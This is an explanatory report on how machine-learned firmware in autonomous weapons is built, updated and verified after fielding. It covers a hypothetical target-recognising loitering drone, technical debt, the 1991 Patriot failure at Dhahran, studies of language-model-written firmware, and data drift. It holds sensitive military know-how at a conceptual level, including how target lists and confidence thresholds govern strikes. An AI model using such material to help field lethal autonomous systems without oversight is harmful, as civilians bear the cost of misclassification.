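# Verifying and updating machine-learned firmware in autonomous weapons after deployment

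## What machine-learned firmware is and how it changes after a weapon is fielded

Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs its hardware, from the code that starts the processor to the programs that read a sensor or move a fin. An autonomous weapon, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once it is active, depends on firmware for everything it does between activation and impact. In some of these weapons, part of the firmware is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that engineers set by training it on examples. Armed forces can replace the code, the network or both after a weapon enters service. The replacement may correct a fault or add a capability, but the weapon then differs from the one they tested and approved.

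### Autonomous weapons, with and without machine learning

There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons that a supervisor can override, provided they need no further input to attack. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the 2023 version omits "human".

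The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons by what it calls their critical functions. Under its 2016 definition, reproduced in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022), a weapon is autonomous if it can both select a target (search for, detect, identify, track) and attack it without human intervention. The American definition emphasises what happens after activation, while the ICRC's emphasises particular tasks. Both depend on what the human does, and neither mentions machine learning.

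Many autonomous weapons have no machine-learned firmware. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radar emissions, uses simple tracking functions and behaves predictably, according to Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. The simplest control systems consist only of if–then rules. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a landmine that detonates if the weight on it lies between two limits. (The American directive excludes mines from its scope, but the logic is the same.) Boulanin and Verbruggen date automated target recognition to the 1970s, and found that most weapons able to acquire and engage targets by themselves were defensive ones under human supervision, meant to fire on their own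 only when a person would be too slow.

In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen still called machine learning in weapons experimental, but that description is out of date. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list deployed military systems with AI capabilities, including the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its targets and has been widely used in Ukraine. The list is weaker evidence of machine learning in fielded weapons than it looks, because they include any platform with publicly documented "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities" and say only that the Lancet "reportedly" uses AI targeting. Autonomous weapons and weapons that use machine learning also remain separate categories. A US official quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) expected AI to play a growing role but said that not all autonomous weapons would incorporate it.

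The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update of the American directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on June 5, which put the deadline in early September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. No revised text was publicly known in early October 2026.

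### The layers of a weapon's firmware

One invented example is a small drone that circles over an area and looks for armoured vehicles. An operator draws a box on a map and launches the drone. A camera feeds images to an onboard network, which sorts the vehicles in the images into five classes (tank, armoured personnel carrier, truck, car, tractor) and gives each classification a score between 0 and 1. The drone attacks a vehicle inside the box if its class is on the target list (tanks and armoured personnel carriers) and its score stays at 0.90 or higher for ten frames in a row. Nobody confirms the strike, so the drone is an autonomous weapon under both definitions.

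When the battery connects, start-up code sets up the processor and memory, may check the rest of the software for tampering, and then loads the operating system. On a weapon, this is usually a small real-time system, which mainly schedules the processor's work so that urgent tasks finish on time. For example, a drone's autopilot has to correct its attitude many times a second, and processing camera images must not delay it. Some devices have no operating system and run one program in a loop.

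The sensor drivers are the next layer up. The camera driver sets the exposure, collects the raw values from the sensor chip and outputs them as a timestamped image. Other drivers collect and timestamp readings from the satellite receiver and the gyroscopes.

The program that runs the network, which engineers call the inference engine or runtime, takes the picture, scales it to the size the network expects and carries out the arithmetic layer by layer. Ordinary programmers write this code, and it contains no knowledge of vehicles. That knowledge is in the weights, a file of numbers. A single unit of the network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function:

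y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The first units take pixel values as their inputs, later units take the results of earlier ones, and the last few produce the scores for the five classes. (Training sets the constant b as well, and it counts here among the weights.)

The last part of the software is the code that acts on the scores. It follows a vehicle from frame to frame, compares its class with the target list, checks its position against the box on the map and steers the drone. The fuzing code controls when the warhead can arm and when it detonates. Designers commonly put this function on separate electronics so that, whatever the rest of the software does, the warhead stays safe until conditions are met, such as the drone having sensed its launch and flown a minimum distance. Boulanin and Verbruggen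 divide autonomy in any physical system into sensing, deciding and acting. In the drone, the network is part of sensing, and the decision to attack is a short written rule applied to the network's output.

The layers depend on each other. A new camera driver that brightens the picture changes the network's input, even if the weights stay the same. For testing, a version is therefore one exact combination of code, weights and settings installed on a weapon.

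### From training data to the installed image

The weights begin as random numbers. Engineers collect pictures, and people label each one with the right answer. The training program shows the network a batch of pictures and measures how wrong its scores are with a formula, the loss L, which is large when the network gives the right class a low score. It then computes for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

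w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss for that weight and η is the size of the step. After a great many steps, the loss levels off. The engineers check the result on pictures they kept out of training and save the weights.

This network is usually too big for the drone. If it has 10 million weights and the training computer stores each in four bytes, the file takes up 40 megabytes, and the drone's chip may also be slow at arithmetic with fractions. A standard remedy is quantisation, which replaces each weight with a whole number that fits into one byte:

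q = round(w / s), where s = (largest absolute weight) / 127

If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, s is about 0.00394, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 31. When the chip multiplies 31 by s, it gets about 0.1220, so the weight has shifted by just over one per cent. The file shrinks to 10 megabytes. Engineers may also delete weights close to zero, or train a smaller network to imitate the larger one. All of these steps alter the function slightly, which can change how it classifies some pictures near the border between two classes.

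A conversion tool next rearranges the network for the drone's chip. The build system packs the converted weights, the code and the default settings into one file, called the image, and the manufacturer adds a digital signature so that the drone can reject files from anyone else. A technician loads the image over a cable or a radio link. The numbers that make up the network in the drone now differ from those the engineers checked after training, so testers have to state which version they tested.

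Machine-learned firmware is firmware that includes a trained model, whose behaviour is learned from data rather than set by written rules. The term is not standard. Engineers who put networks on small chips tend to say "embedded machine learning" or "edge AI", while people in weapons policy tend to say "AI-enabled systems". The closest category in the policy literature is "AI-LAWS", from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who propose special oversight for any system that needs machine learning to function and uses it in decisions or advice on lethal force. Their category is wider because it includes headquarters software that recommends targets to commanders, whereas firmware runs in the weapon. If the hypothetical drone sent its pictures to a ground station and the network ran there, the drone's firmware would contain no learned part.

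An inspector can find the rule "attack only at 0.90 or higher" in the code or the settings and understand it by reading it, but the learned weights contain no readable description of a tank. The learned part also makes unfamiliar mistakes. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an experiment in which image-recognition software labeled a lion as a library after a change to the picture too slight for the human eye to see.

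### Four kinds of change

A code patch changes written instructions. Suppose the drone's camera driver timestamps each frame a fifth of a second late, so the drone aims behind moving vehicles. Engineers correct a few lines of code and leave the weights unchanged. A reviewer can compare the old and new lines, although in old and poorly documented code (a form of technical debt) it may be hard to tell what else relies on them.

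Retraining the network changes what it recognises. For example, if crews start covering their tanks with nets and welded cages, the drone may fail to recognise them. Engineers then add pictures of such tanks to the training data, retrain the network and issue a new weights file, without changing the code. Comparing the old and new weights files is of little use, because almost every number will have changed and the differences do not show which vehicles the drone now classifies differently. It may now misclassify some that it used to classify correctly.

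Changing the target list or a setting leaves the code and weights as they are. For example, if a drone's network can already recognise trucks, an officer can add "truck" to the target list in a settings file, and the drone may then attack a kind of vehicle that civilians drive everywhere. Lowering the required confidence score from 0.90 to 0.80 is a similar change. These changes involve the fewest bytes, but they can have the largest effect on who gets hit.

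Learning in operation means that the model changes its own weights after fielding, without anyone issuing a new version. For example, the drone might treat every vehicle it scored above 0.95 as correctly labelled and train on the picture in flight. Two drones that left the factory identical would then differ after a week over different terrain. Errors could also reinforce themselves, because a drone that once scored a certain type of tractor as a tank at 0.96 would train on that label and give the same type of tractor a higher tank score next time.

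A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while the weapon is in use. The drone's model stays frozen through the first three changes, because people make them between flights and can give each result a version number. It also stays frozen if the drone records pictures that engineers later use for retraining at home, or if its tracker stores a particular vehicle's appearance for a minute, since that memory is separate from the weights. The same input to the same version should give the same scores, but a frozen model can still give a confident wrong answer about a new type of vehicle, and its accuracy can decline because battlefield conditions no longer match the training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore list the loss of performance over time as a separate problem from adaptivity.

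Some official definitions of autonomous weapons include learning during operation. China's 2018 definition, one of 12 that Taddeo and Blanchard compare, includes "evolution", meaning that the device learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations. France wrote in 2016 that such weapons would "most likely possess self-learning capabilities" and that they did not yet exist. A drone that picks its own targets but does not learn during operation would not meet China's definition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to thresholds of this sort because they exclude most of the systems that are deployed or close to it. The objection seems right, because retrained weights and edited target lists can change whom a weapon attacks even if it learns nothing in flight.

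The US Department of Defense directive instead makes a new review depend on how much the weapon has changed. If a weapon is subject to senior review, a modified version needs a new one when its "system algorithms" or "intended target sets", among other things, differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. Adding trucks to the target list plainly meets that test if the earlier approval did not cover them. Retrained weights are a less clear case, because engineers could disagree about whether the weights are the algorithm or only numbers it uses. Treating them as the algorithm fits the purpose of the review better, but the provision does not settle the point. It also assumes that somebody has a modified version to submit, whereas a weapon that learns in operation would change without anyone producing one. A state's legal review of a changed weapon is separate and has its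 own threshold.

### Verification, validation, testing, certification and audit

People often use these five words loosely, and a weapon can pass on one count while failing on another. Each answers its own question.

| Term | Question | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its stated requirements? | Does the network find at least 95% of the tanks in the agreed test pictures? |
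| Validation | Do the requirements and the system suit the real use? | Do those pictures resemble the vehicles, terrain and weather that the drone will meet? |
| Testing | What does the system do in these trials? | How many of 40 vehicles on a range does it classify correctly in rain? |
| Certification | Does the responsible authority allow the use of this version, and under which conditions? | May units fly this version at night, or near a town? |
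| Audit | Do the records, code, data or devices bear out the developer's claims, in the eyes of someone else? | Is the image on this drone the one that passed the tests? |

Testing produces evidence that verification, validation, certification and auditing all use. Verification is the narrowest of these. The drone could pass verification by finding 95% of the tanks in the test pictures, but fail validation because the pictures were all taken in summer and the war is in winter, which could make it useless or dangerous. An authority could also certify the drone on good evidence, while an audit found a different version of the firmware in the depot.

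Verification needs a requirement to check against, and requirements for the learned part are hard to write. Testers can check "find 95% of tanks" by counting, but nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a tank is. The labelled pictures stand in for that specification, so anyone validating the drone has to examine them as well as the software. The US Department of Defense directive gives the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversight of "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For AI-enabled systems, it leaves the policy on what counts as a requirement, and as testable, to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer.

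## Technical debt in weapon firmware

The code around a trained network can be much older than the network, and the engineers who change it may not have written it. Software engineers call the extra work caused by hasty or poorly documented code technical debt. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, an account of a program for managing short-term investments, Cunningham (1992) wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt". A little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. Until they do, the time they lose to imperfect code is the interest, and Cunningham warned that the debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

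The US Congress defined technical debt in section 835 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, which ordered a study of such debt in military software. According to the text in Wifcon's *Independent study on technical debt in software-intensive systems*, technical debt is any element of design or implementation that is expedient in the short term but can make a later change "costlier or impossible".

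Suppose the camera on the hypothetical drone delivers 30 frames per second, and engineers in a hurry write the number 30 into six parts of the program instead of storing it once. The drone works, but years later a new camera delivers 25 frames per second, and a maintainer corrects five of the six places and misses the one in the tracker. A vehicle driving at 10 metres per second now moves 0.4 metres between frames, but the tracker still multiplies that distance by 30 and gets 12 metres per second, so the drone aims too far ahead. A tester who doesn't know about the six places cannot tell from the description of the change that the tracker needs testing.

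### Debt in machine-learning systems

Machine learning adds forms of technical debt that ordinary code does not have. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues that a learned component is quick to build but often very expensive to maintain.

One cause is entanglement. A network combines all its inputs, so engineers cannot improve its handling of one input in isolation. Sculley and colleagues explain that if the values of one input change, the weights or importance of all the others may change too, and that adding or removing an input can have the same effect. They call this the CACE principle, for "changing anything changes everything". For example, if engineers add an infrared camera so that the drone can recognise tanks at night, retraining with the extra input can alter how the network uses colour in daylight, even though the daylight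 pictures have not changed.

The slogan exaggerates a little. Changing one input to a frozen model doesn't change any of the weights, and many of the outputs may stay the same too. The principle is better read as a warning that engineers cannot rule out an effect on any output until they have checked.

Hidden feedback arises when two systems influence each other's data without any direct connection. Suppose a scouting drone with its own network decides which roads an attack drone flies over, and the attack drone collects its new training pictures on those roads. An update to the scouting network changes which pictures the attack drone collects, and so changes the next version of the attack network, even though no code links the two networks.

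Sculley and colleagues also describe undeclared consumers, which are other programs that use a model's output without the model's developers knowing. A program at headquarters might read the attack drone's scores from its radio link and count every score above 0.95 as a confirmed tank. If retraining raises the network's scores slightly overall, the count goes up, and the people who retrained the network have no reason to check it.

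The 2015 paper draws on experience at Google and does not measure how common any of these problems are. Later researchers have mostly added to the list of problems. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and sorts 31 types of debt into seven classes by cause: data and libraries, models and code, algorithms, architecture, operation, documentation, and testing. It links these types to six safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities, and collects 34 recommendations, such as monitoring a model for drift and detecting inputs unlike its training data.

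Of the 34 recommendations, 26 concern security and only eight concern safety. This split may have more to do with which problems researchers have studied than with which do the most harm. Because the review counts types of debt in the literature, a weapons developer cannot use it to estimate how likely a given type is to cause an accident. Its most useful point for weapons is that safety and security risks overlap. For example, a maintainer can break an undocumented input to the network by mistake, and an attacker can manipulate it.

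### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. An American Patriot air-defence battery was protecting the area but never fired. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), auditors from Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO) traced the failure to the battery's software after interviewing the Army's software maintainers and reading the tracking programs. The software had no machine-learned components, so the case shows what technical debt can do in ordinary code.

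When a Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed only the radar signals from the range gate, an area around that predicted point. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and continued tracking it.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, however, 0.1 has infinitely many digits (0.000110011001100…), just as 1/3 does in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The stored number was therefore too small by about 0.000000095, according to University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*. The clock reached a count of 3,600,000 after 100 hours, which gives

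3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated the error, and the resulting shift of the range gate, for different running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by half or more, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100. (The distances in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the Mach 5 that GAO gives elsewhere, or 1,676 metres per second, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too much.)

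This account is incomplete, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by nearly the same amount, the error mostly cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* offered an explanation in July 1992. The software was about 20 years old and written in assembly language, a notation close to the processor's own instructions. When the Army adapted it to fast ballistic missiles, programmers added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not add the new routine to all of them.

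After 100 hours, if the old conversion handles two pulses half a second apart, the computer calculates an interval of 0.4999995 seconds, which is close enough. If the old conversion handles the earlier pulse and the new one handles the later pulse, the computer calculates 0.8433 seconds and looks for the Scud more than half a kilometre from its actual position. The repair therefore made individual times more accurate but the difference between them much less accurate. Skeel attributes his account only to "further inquiries", and GAO does not mention the new routine. But his account, unlike GAO's, explains why the error did not cancel.

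The unfinished repair was a clear case of technical debt, because the same calculation appeared in many places and a later change was easy to get wrong. The 24-bit arithmetic is a less obvious example. The Patriot's designers expected it to defend against aircraft in Europe flying at up to Mach 2, and to move after a few hours in one place. The error would have stayed small under those conditions, so their choice was reasonable at the time. The Army then used the system in a fixed position for days against targets more than twice as fast. That was a failure of validation, because the requirements no longer matched how the system was used.

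The delay came after the Army learned of the problem. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so officials could have calculated that it would reach 50% after 20 hours, but they did not. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

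Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) give slightly different dates. According to these documents, a tape with the correction arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but nobody installed it in this battery until after the attack. The dates are compatible if the tape took two more days to reach Dhahran. The documents also show that technicians considered the flaw minor because they did not expect anyone to run the computers for more than several hours at a time.

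Complete repairs or faster delivery would have removed this fault before the attack. A precise warning would have too, because restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. But none of these would have guaranteed an interception. Army investigators said they would never be certain of the exact cause, and Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

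The case also suggests that updating old firmware faster can create new problems. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times between August 1990 and February 1991, and according to Skeel, one of the hurried changes made then created the fault. Each installation also took a battery out of action for at least one to two hours, which gave its crew a reason to wait.

Better records might have exposed the fault earlier. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to connect external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did use them, and that is how the Army learned of the shift.

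### Debt in US military software

GAO found wider problems of the same kind in the early 1990s. *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* described systems too inflexible to meet changing requirements, tests that used inaccurate models, and projects that never tested the whole system together.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute carried out the study of technical debt that Congress ordered in section 835 and delivered its findings in December 2023, according to *Addressing Technical Debt in Software-Intensive Systems*, an event notice from NDIA, a defence-industry association. The researchers concluded that some military programs recognised the importance of managing debt. A number had set up practices for doing so, according to GovEvents' *Addressing Technical Debt in Software-Intensive Systems*, and the Department of Defense published several guidance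 documents on the subject during the study. The researchers recommended that the department keep updating its policy and support research into better tools and data collection.

These findings describe awareness of debt and practices for handling it, but they don't measure how much debt the weapons contain. A program can carefully list its shortcuts and still have many. *Examples of Technical Debt's Cybersecurity Impact* (Nord, Ozkaya and Woody, 2021), from the same institute, calls the accumulation of debt common in software-intensive systems, including during the years of maintenance after delivery, but this is an informed judgement rather than a measured rate for weapons.

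The available numbers on development methods are also indirect evidence of technical debt. GAO reported in 2023 that 45 of 58 major weapon programs (78%) said they used modern software development approaches, up from 43 of 59 (73%) a year earlier. The programs reported only limited use of the practices that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had recommended. Modern methods' short cycles of writing and revising can help a team remove debt early, but they can also add debt faster if the team keeps releasing features and never goes back to clean up the code.

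In *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology, decided against specific recommendations on how to use machine learning in this software, partly because the technology was changing too fast. But it warned that code and design reviews, the traditional ways of finding problems in software, may provide little evidence about whether a learned component is safe, because its behaviour depends on numbers set during training. If the committee is right, these reviews, which are one of the main tools for finding debt, largely fail on the network that processes the drone's camera images, even though they work on the camera's driver.

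### Whether debt makes a learned component harder to verify

Technical debt and machine learning may make each other worse. When engineers train a network on images processed by an old driver, the network adapts to whatever the driver does to them. Nobody has fully documented those effects. If a maintainer later corrects the driver, the network's input changes without anyone noticing, and the earlier test results no longer show how the weapon behaves.

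For example, suppose a forgotten fault in the drone's camera driver adds 16 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The network has only ever received such pictures. A maintainer finds the fault and removes it, so every pixel value drops by 16, or by about 0.063 once the software has scaled the values to lie between 0 and 1. For a unit in the network's first layer, the change in the sum is

Δ = −0.063 × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

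If the weights add up to 2, the sum falls by about 0.13. If they add up to zero, as they can in a unit that responds only to edges, the sum does not change. Later layers can shrink the difference or enlarge it. A tank that used to score 0.92 might now score 0.89, and the drone, which requires 0.90 to attack, would stop attacking it. A tractor's score could instead rise past 0.90, and the drone would start attacking it.

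The first step is plausible but depends on how the network was trained. Engineers often brighten and darken training pictures at random, which teaches the network to tolerate this sort of shift. The National Academies point out that a small change to a network's input can greatly change its output, but the most striking examples involve changes designed to fool the network, and a driver correction is not. If the engineers had collected the training pictures with a different camera and a driver that worked correctly, the correction would bring the drone's pictures closer to the training data and would probably help.

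A hand-written tracker can depend on a quirk of its driver, just as a machine-learned one can, but the dependence is easier to find in written code. If the tracker subtracts 16 to correct the driver's output, engineers can search the code for that number and may find the line. In a network, the dependence is spread over many weights, so this kind of search won't reveal it.

The weakest part of the argument is the word "unnoticed" in the third step. If engineers have kept raw camera data, they can run it through the old and new drivers and compare the pictures. In this example every pixel would differ, and the comparison would take little effort. They could then run both sets of pictures through the network and count the changed classifications, which is a simple regression test. The argument therefore shows that debt makes verification harder when a team considers a driver patch too small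 to retest, but not that the effect is undetectable.

Modular design is one reply to the argument. Cunningham thought that dividing a program into self-contained parts made technical debt practical to remove, because programmers could then rewrite one part without disturbing the rest. The drone's engineers could specify the exact picture size, brightness range and delay that the camera driver must deliver, and a separate check would reject any picture outside the specification. If the maintainer's correction violated the specification, the failure would then be visible.

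Modular design with written requirements would help with the faults that people think to specify. But Sculley and colleagues object that "the real world does not fit into tidy encapsulation". The network can use anything in the picture that helped during training, including a faint noise pattern from the sensor that no engineer would think to specify, so two drivers could both meet the written requirements and still lead to different scores. Modular design narrows the search for the cause and lets engineers save the exact pictures that pass from driver to network, but they still have to test the two together.

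The other option is to rewrite the old code, which was Cunningham's own remedy. A new, well-documented driver makes every later change easier. But if a network has adapted to the old driver, a rewrite is a bigger change for it than any patch. Engineers would have to reproduce the old quirks deliberately, or retrain the network on pictures from the new driver and verify it again. Stopping halfway is also dangerous, as happened with the Patriot, whose programmers added a better conversion routine in some places but left the old one in others. Rewriting makes most sense when a new network is due anyway, because developers will already need fresh test results.

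### Firmware written and repaired by language models

Language models, which are neural networks trained on text, can also write code and might make rewriting it much cheaper. The National Academies suggested in 2025 that flexible software designs could matter less if AI became good at restructuring code, but judged that it still needed to improve. They also cited studies of AI-written code. In one, at least 40% of the code from an early coding assistant had well-known kinds of security weakness. In another, 24–29% of the AI-generated code in public projects had such weaknesses. Current models are much stronger than the ones in those studies, and most of that code was not firmware.

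Abtahi and Azim (2025), in *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, directly tested firmware written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The programs read sensors and handled network messages on a small real-time operating system. The researchers ran them in an emulator (software that imitates a processor), fed them random and malformed data, scanned the code for dangerous patterns and checked whether tasks finished on time. When a test found a fault, GPT-4 received the error report and wrote a correction. In some runs, specialised AI agents helped find faults, speed up the code or check it against standards.

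GPT-4 without the agents fixed 67.3% of the faults that the tests identified, and with all the agents it fixed 92.4%. These percentages exclude faults that the tests missed. The longest observed running time of a critical task fell from 12.8 to 8.6 milliseconds, but an autopilot needs an upper limit that holds in every case. The researchers used no physical hardware and had no human-written firmware for comparison.

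A larger and newer experiment tested whether AI-written firmware worked as intended. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of eight models 598 tasks, which involved programming devices such as a keypad lock or a water-level display on four types of small processor. Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, the only feedback was whether the code compiled, meaning that it could be turned into a program the processor can run. In the second, the models could also run the code on simulated hardware and read its text output. In the third, they could change sensor readings, press buttons and inspect the simulated parts. Hidden tests then graded all 14,352 attempts.

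With only the compiler, 99.7% of the models' firmware compiled, but 19.9% of the firmware that compiled failed the tests. Text output raised the overall pass rate by only 0.9 percentage points, to 80.8%. Full access to the simulated hardware raised it to 89.1%, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 98.2%.

One task shows why reading the output helped so little. A model had to write firmware that switched a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light. It set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and always reported zero. Zero is also the correct ultraviolet reading in an ordinary room, so the output looked fine. The model found the mistake only once it was able to set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and saw that the sensor still reported zero.

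The models often failed to make good use of full access. Zhao and colleagues analysed 501 failures in this condition. In 43.1% of them, the fault was already visible in the model's own simulation, and in another 34.9%, the model had tested only normal inputs. A human reviewer of weapon firmware could therefore learn a good deal by checking which unusual inputs the model tried.

The researchers loaded 60 programs onto physical boards, and 59 behaved as they had in simulation. The other, a compass program, read only two of the sensor's three axes. According to its data sheet, the genuine sensor stops updating until the program has read all three, so the program failed in simulation. It worked on the physical board because the board had a copy of the sensor without this restriction. If a manufacturer later replaced the copy with the genuine part, the compass would freeze on its first reading,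 although no one had changed the firmware. The program was written from scratch, yet it had the sort of undocumented dependence that the argument about technical debt describes.

There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. GPT-6.1 Sol helped to create the tasks and tests and was then scored on them. Three of the other models had reviewed the tasks or tried them out during development, which could favour them. People spent an average of 4.6 minutes on each task. The larger limitation for weapons is that the models wrote small new programs, and neither experiment required them to repair decades-old assembly code with missing documentation, where rewriting by a model would help most. Good results on new code do not establish that a model would have found every place where the Patriot needed its new routine.

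AI-written firmware may also create technical debt. Cunningham's team was small, and everyone on it knew the whole program at least in general terms, which made large changes easier to accept and carry out. If a model writes a driver that passes its tests and nobody reads it, the maintainers start out with a program they do not know. Abtahi and Azim acknowledge that they did not measure how easy their firmware was to read or maintain. The National Academies still considered expert human review essential for understanding what software does, including its faults. The Pentagon's rules determine whether a weapons program may field such code.

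Short tests would also miss some old kinds of fault. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a test changes a temperature, presses a button and checks the results after 2 and 2.5 seconds. The Patriot's clock would have passed a test of that length, because its error was only 0.0034 seconds after an hour. Finding the error took eight hours of continuous running and a data recorder.

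## Why fielded models are updated and what an update can break

A frozen model's accuracy can fall as the battlefield changes, although the model doesn't accumulate error just by running, as the Patriot's clock did. Armed forces therefore retrain their networks and install new versions, but a new version can misclassify images that the old one classified correctly.

### How a frozen model loses accuracy

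A network's measured accuracy is an average over the pictures that testers happened to use. Suppose the hypothetical drone correctly classifies 98% of vehicles on bare ground but only 80% on snow. If 90% of the test pictures show bare ground, its measured accuracy is

0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 80% = 96.2%

In January, when nine vehicles in ten are standing on snow, the same network scores

0.10 × 98% + 0.90 × 80% = 81.8%

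Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, call this data drift, meaning that the data used to train and test a model no longer reflect the situation in which it operates. They also describe the common practice of splitting one collection of data at random into training and test sets. This can hide the problem, because if the whole collection dates from summer, the test set does too.

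The correct label for the same picture can also change. Colijn and Podar give the example of new military uniforms. In the drone's case, an army might start moving troops in ordinary vans, and a network that labels every van as civilian would then mislabel some of them.

New terrain has a similar effect to a new season. Officials at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, told Bloomberg in 2024 that for underwater drones searching for mines, recognising an object on sand differs from recognising it on rock or among debris. One of them compared the seabed of the Red Sea with that off Hawaii. According to Navy SBIR's call for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, abundant marine life near coasts also creates clutter and makes recognition worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues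 warn that a weapon trained on many landscapes could still underperform in the tropics if its developers validated it only in temperate Europe.

Changing the sensor or its position also changes the images a model receives. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, Ukrainian companies sell recognition software as small modules, some with their own cameras, that fit into anything from a light drone to a turret on a ground vehicle. But a network trained on pictures of tanks taken from above may do worse when a turret's camera shows a tank from the side.

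Camouflage differs from weather because an enemy chooses it in response to the weapon. In 2026 Russian forces began painting trucks with black-and-white stripes, apparently to confuse the recognition software in Ukrainian drones. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint makes the trucks unlike the pictures in the training data. He said engineers would have to retrain the network on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Later photographs showed a truck with swirls instead of stripes.

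The stripes do nothing against a thermal camera and make a truck easier for a human pilot to spot, as Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) points out. The experts who spoke to RFE/RL reasoned from how such networks learn and had no hit rates from before and after the painting. The paint is therefore good evidence that Russian forces consider image recognition a threat, but it gives little indication of how much accuracy a network loses.

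Camouflage makes a network miss a real tank, and a decoy makes it mistake a wooden frame for one, which wastes a drone. CSIS reports that recognition software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that it needs a continuous supply of new battlefield data to keep doing so.

### Update cycles in practice

The US Navy's mine-hunting drones have the best-documented update cycle. The drones scan the seabed with sonar, their networks pick out suspicious shapes, and sailors review the images. In 2022 DIU chose five companies for Project AMMO, to build tools for tracking, modifying and reinstalling these networks. According to Bloomberg, the Navy can send a new network to a drone when it surfaces, whereas crews previously had to take the drone out of the water.

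Verdict (2024) reported DIU's own figure for the time this saves, and Domino Data Lab, the company that integrates the tools, published two more in *Mean time to effect* (2026).

| Origin of the figure | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A DIU official, in Bloomberg | Deploying a network | Six months | Less than a week |
| DIU, in Verdict | Updating a network | Six months | A few days |
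| Domino | Retraining a network | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino | Deploying a network | 6 months | 6 days |

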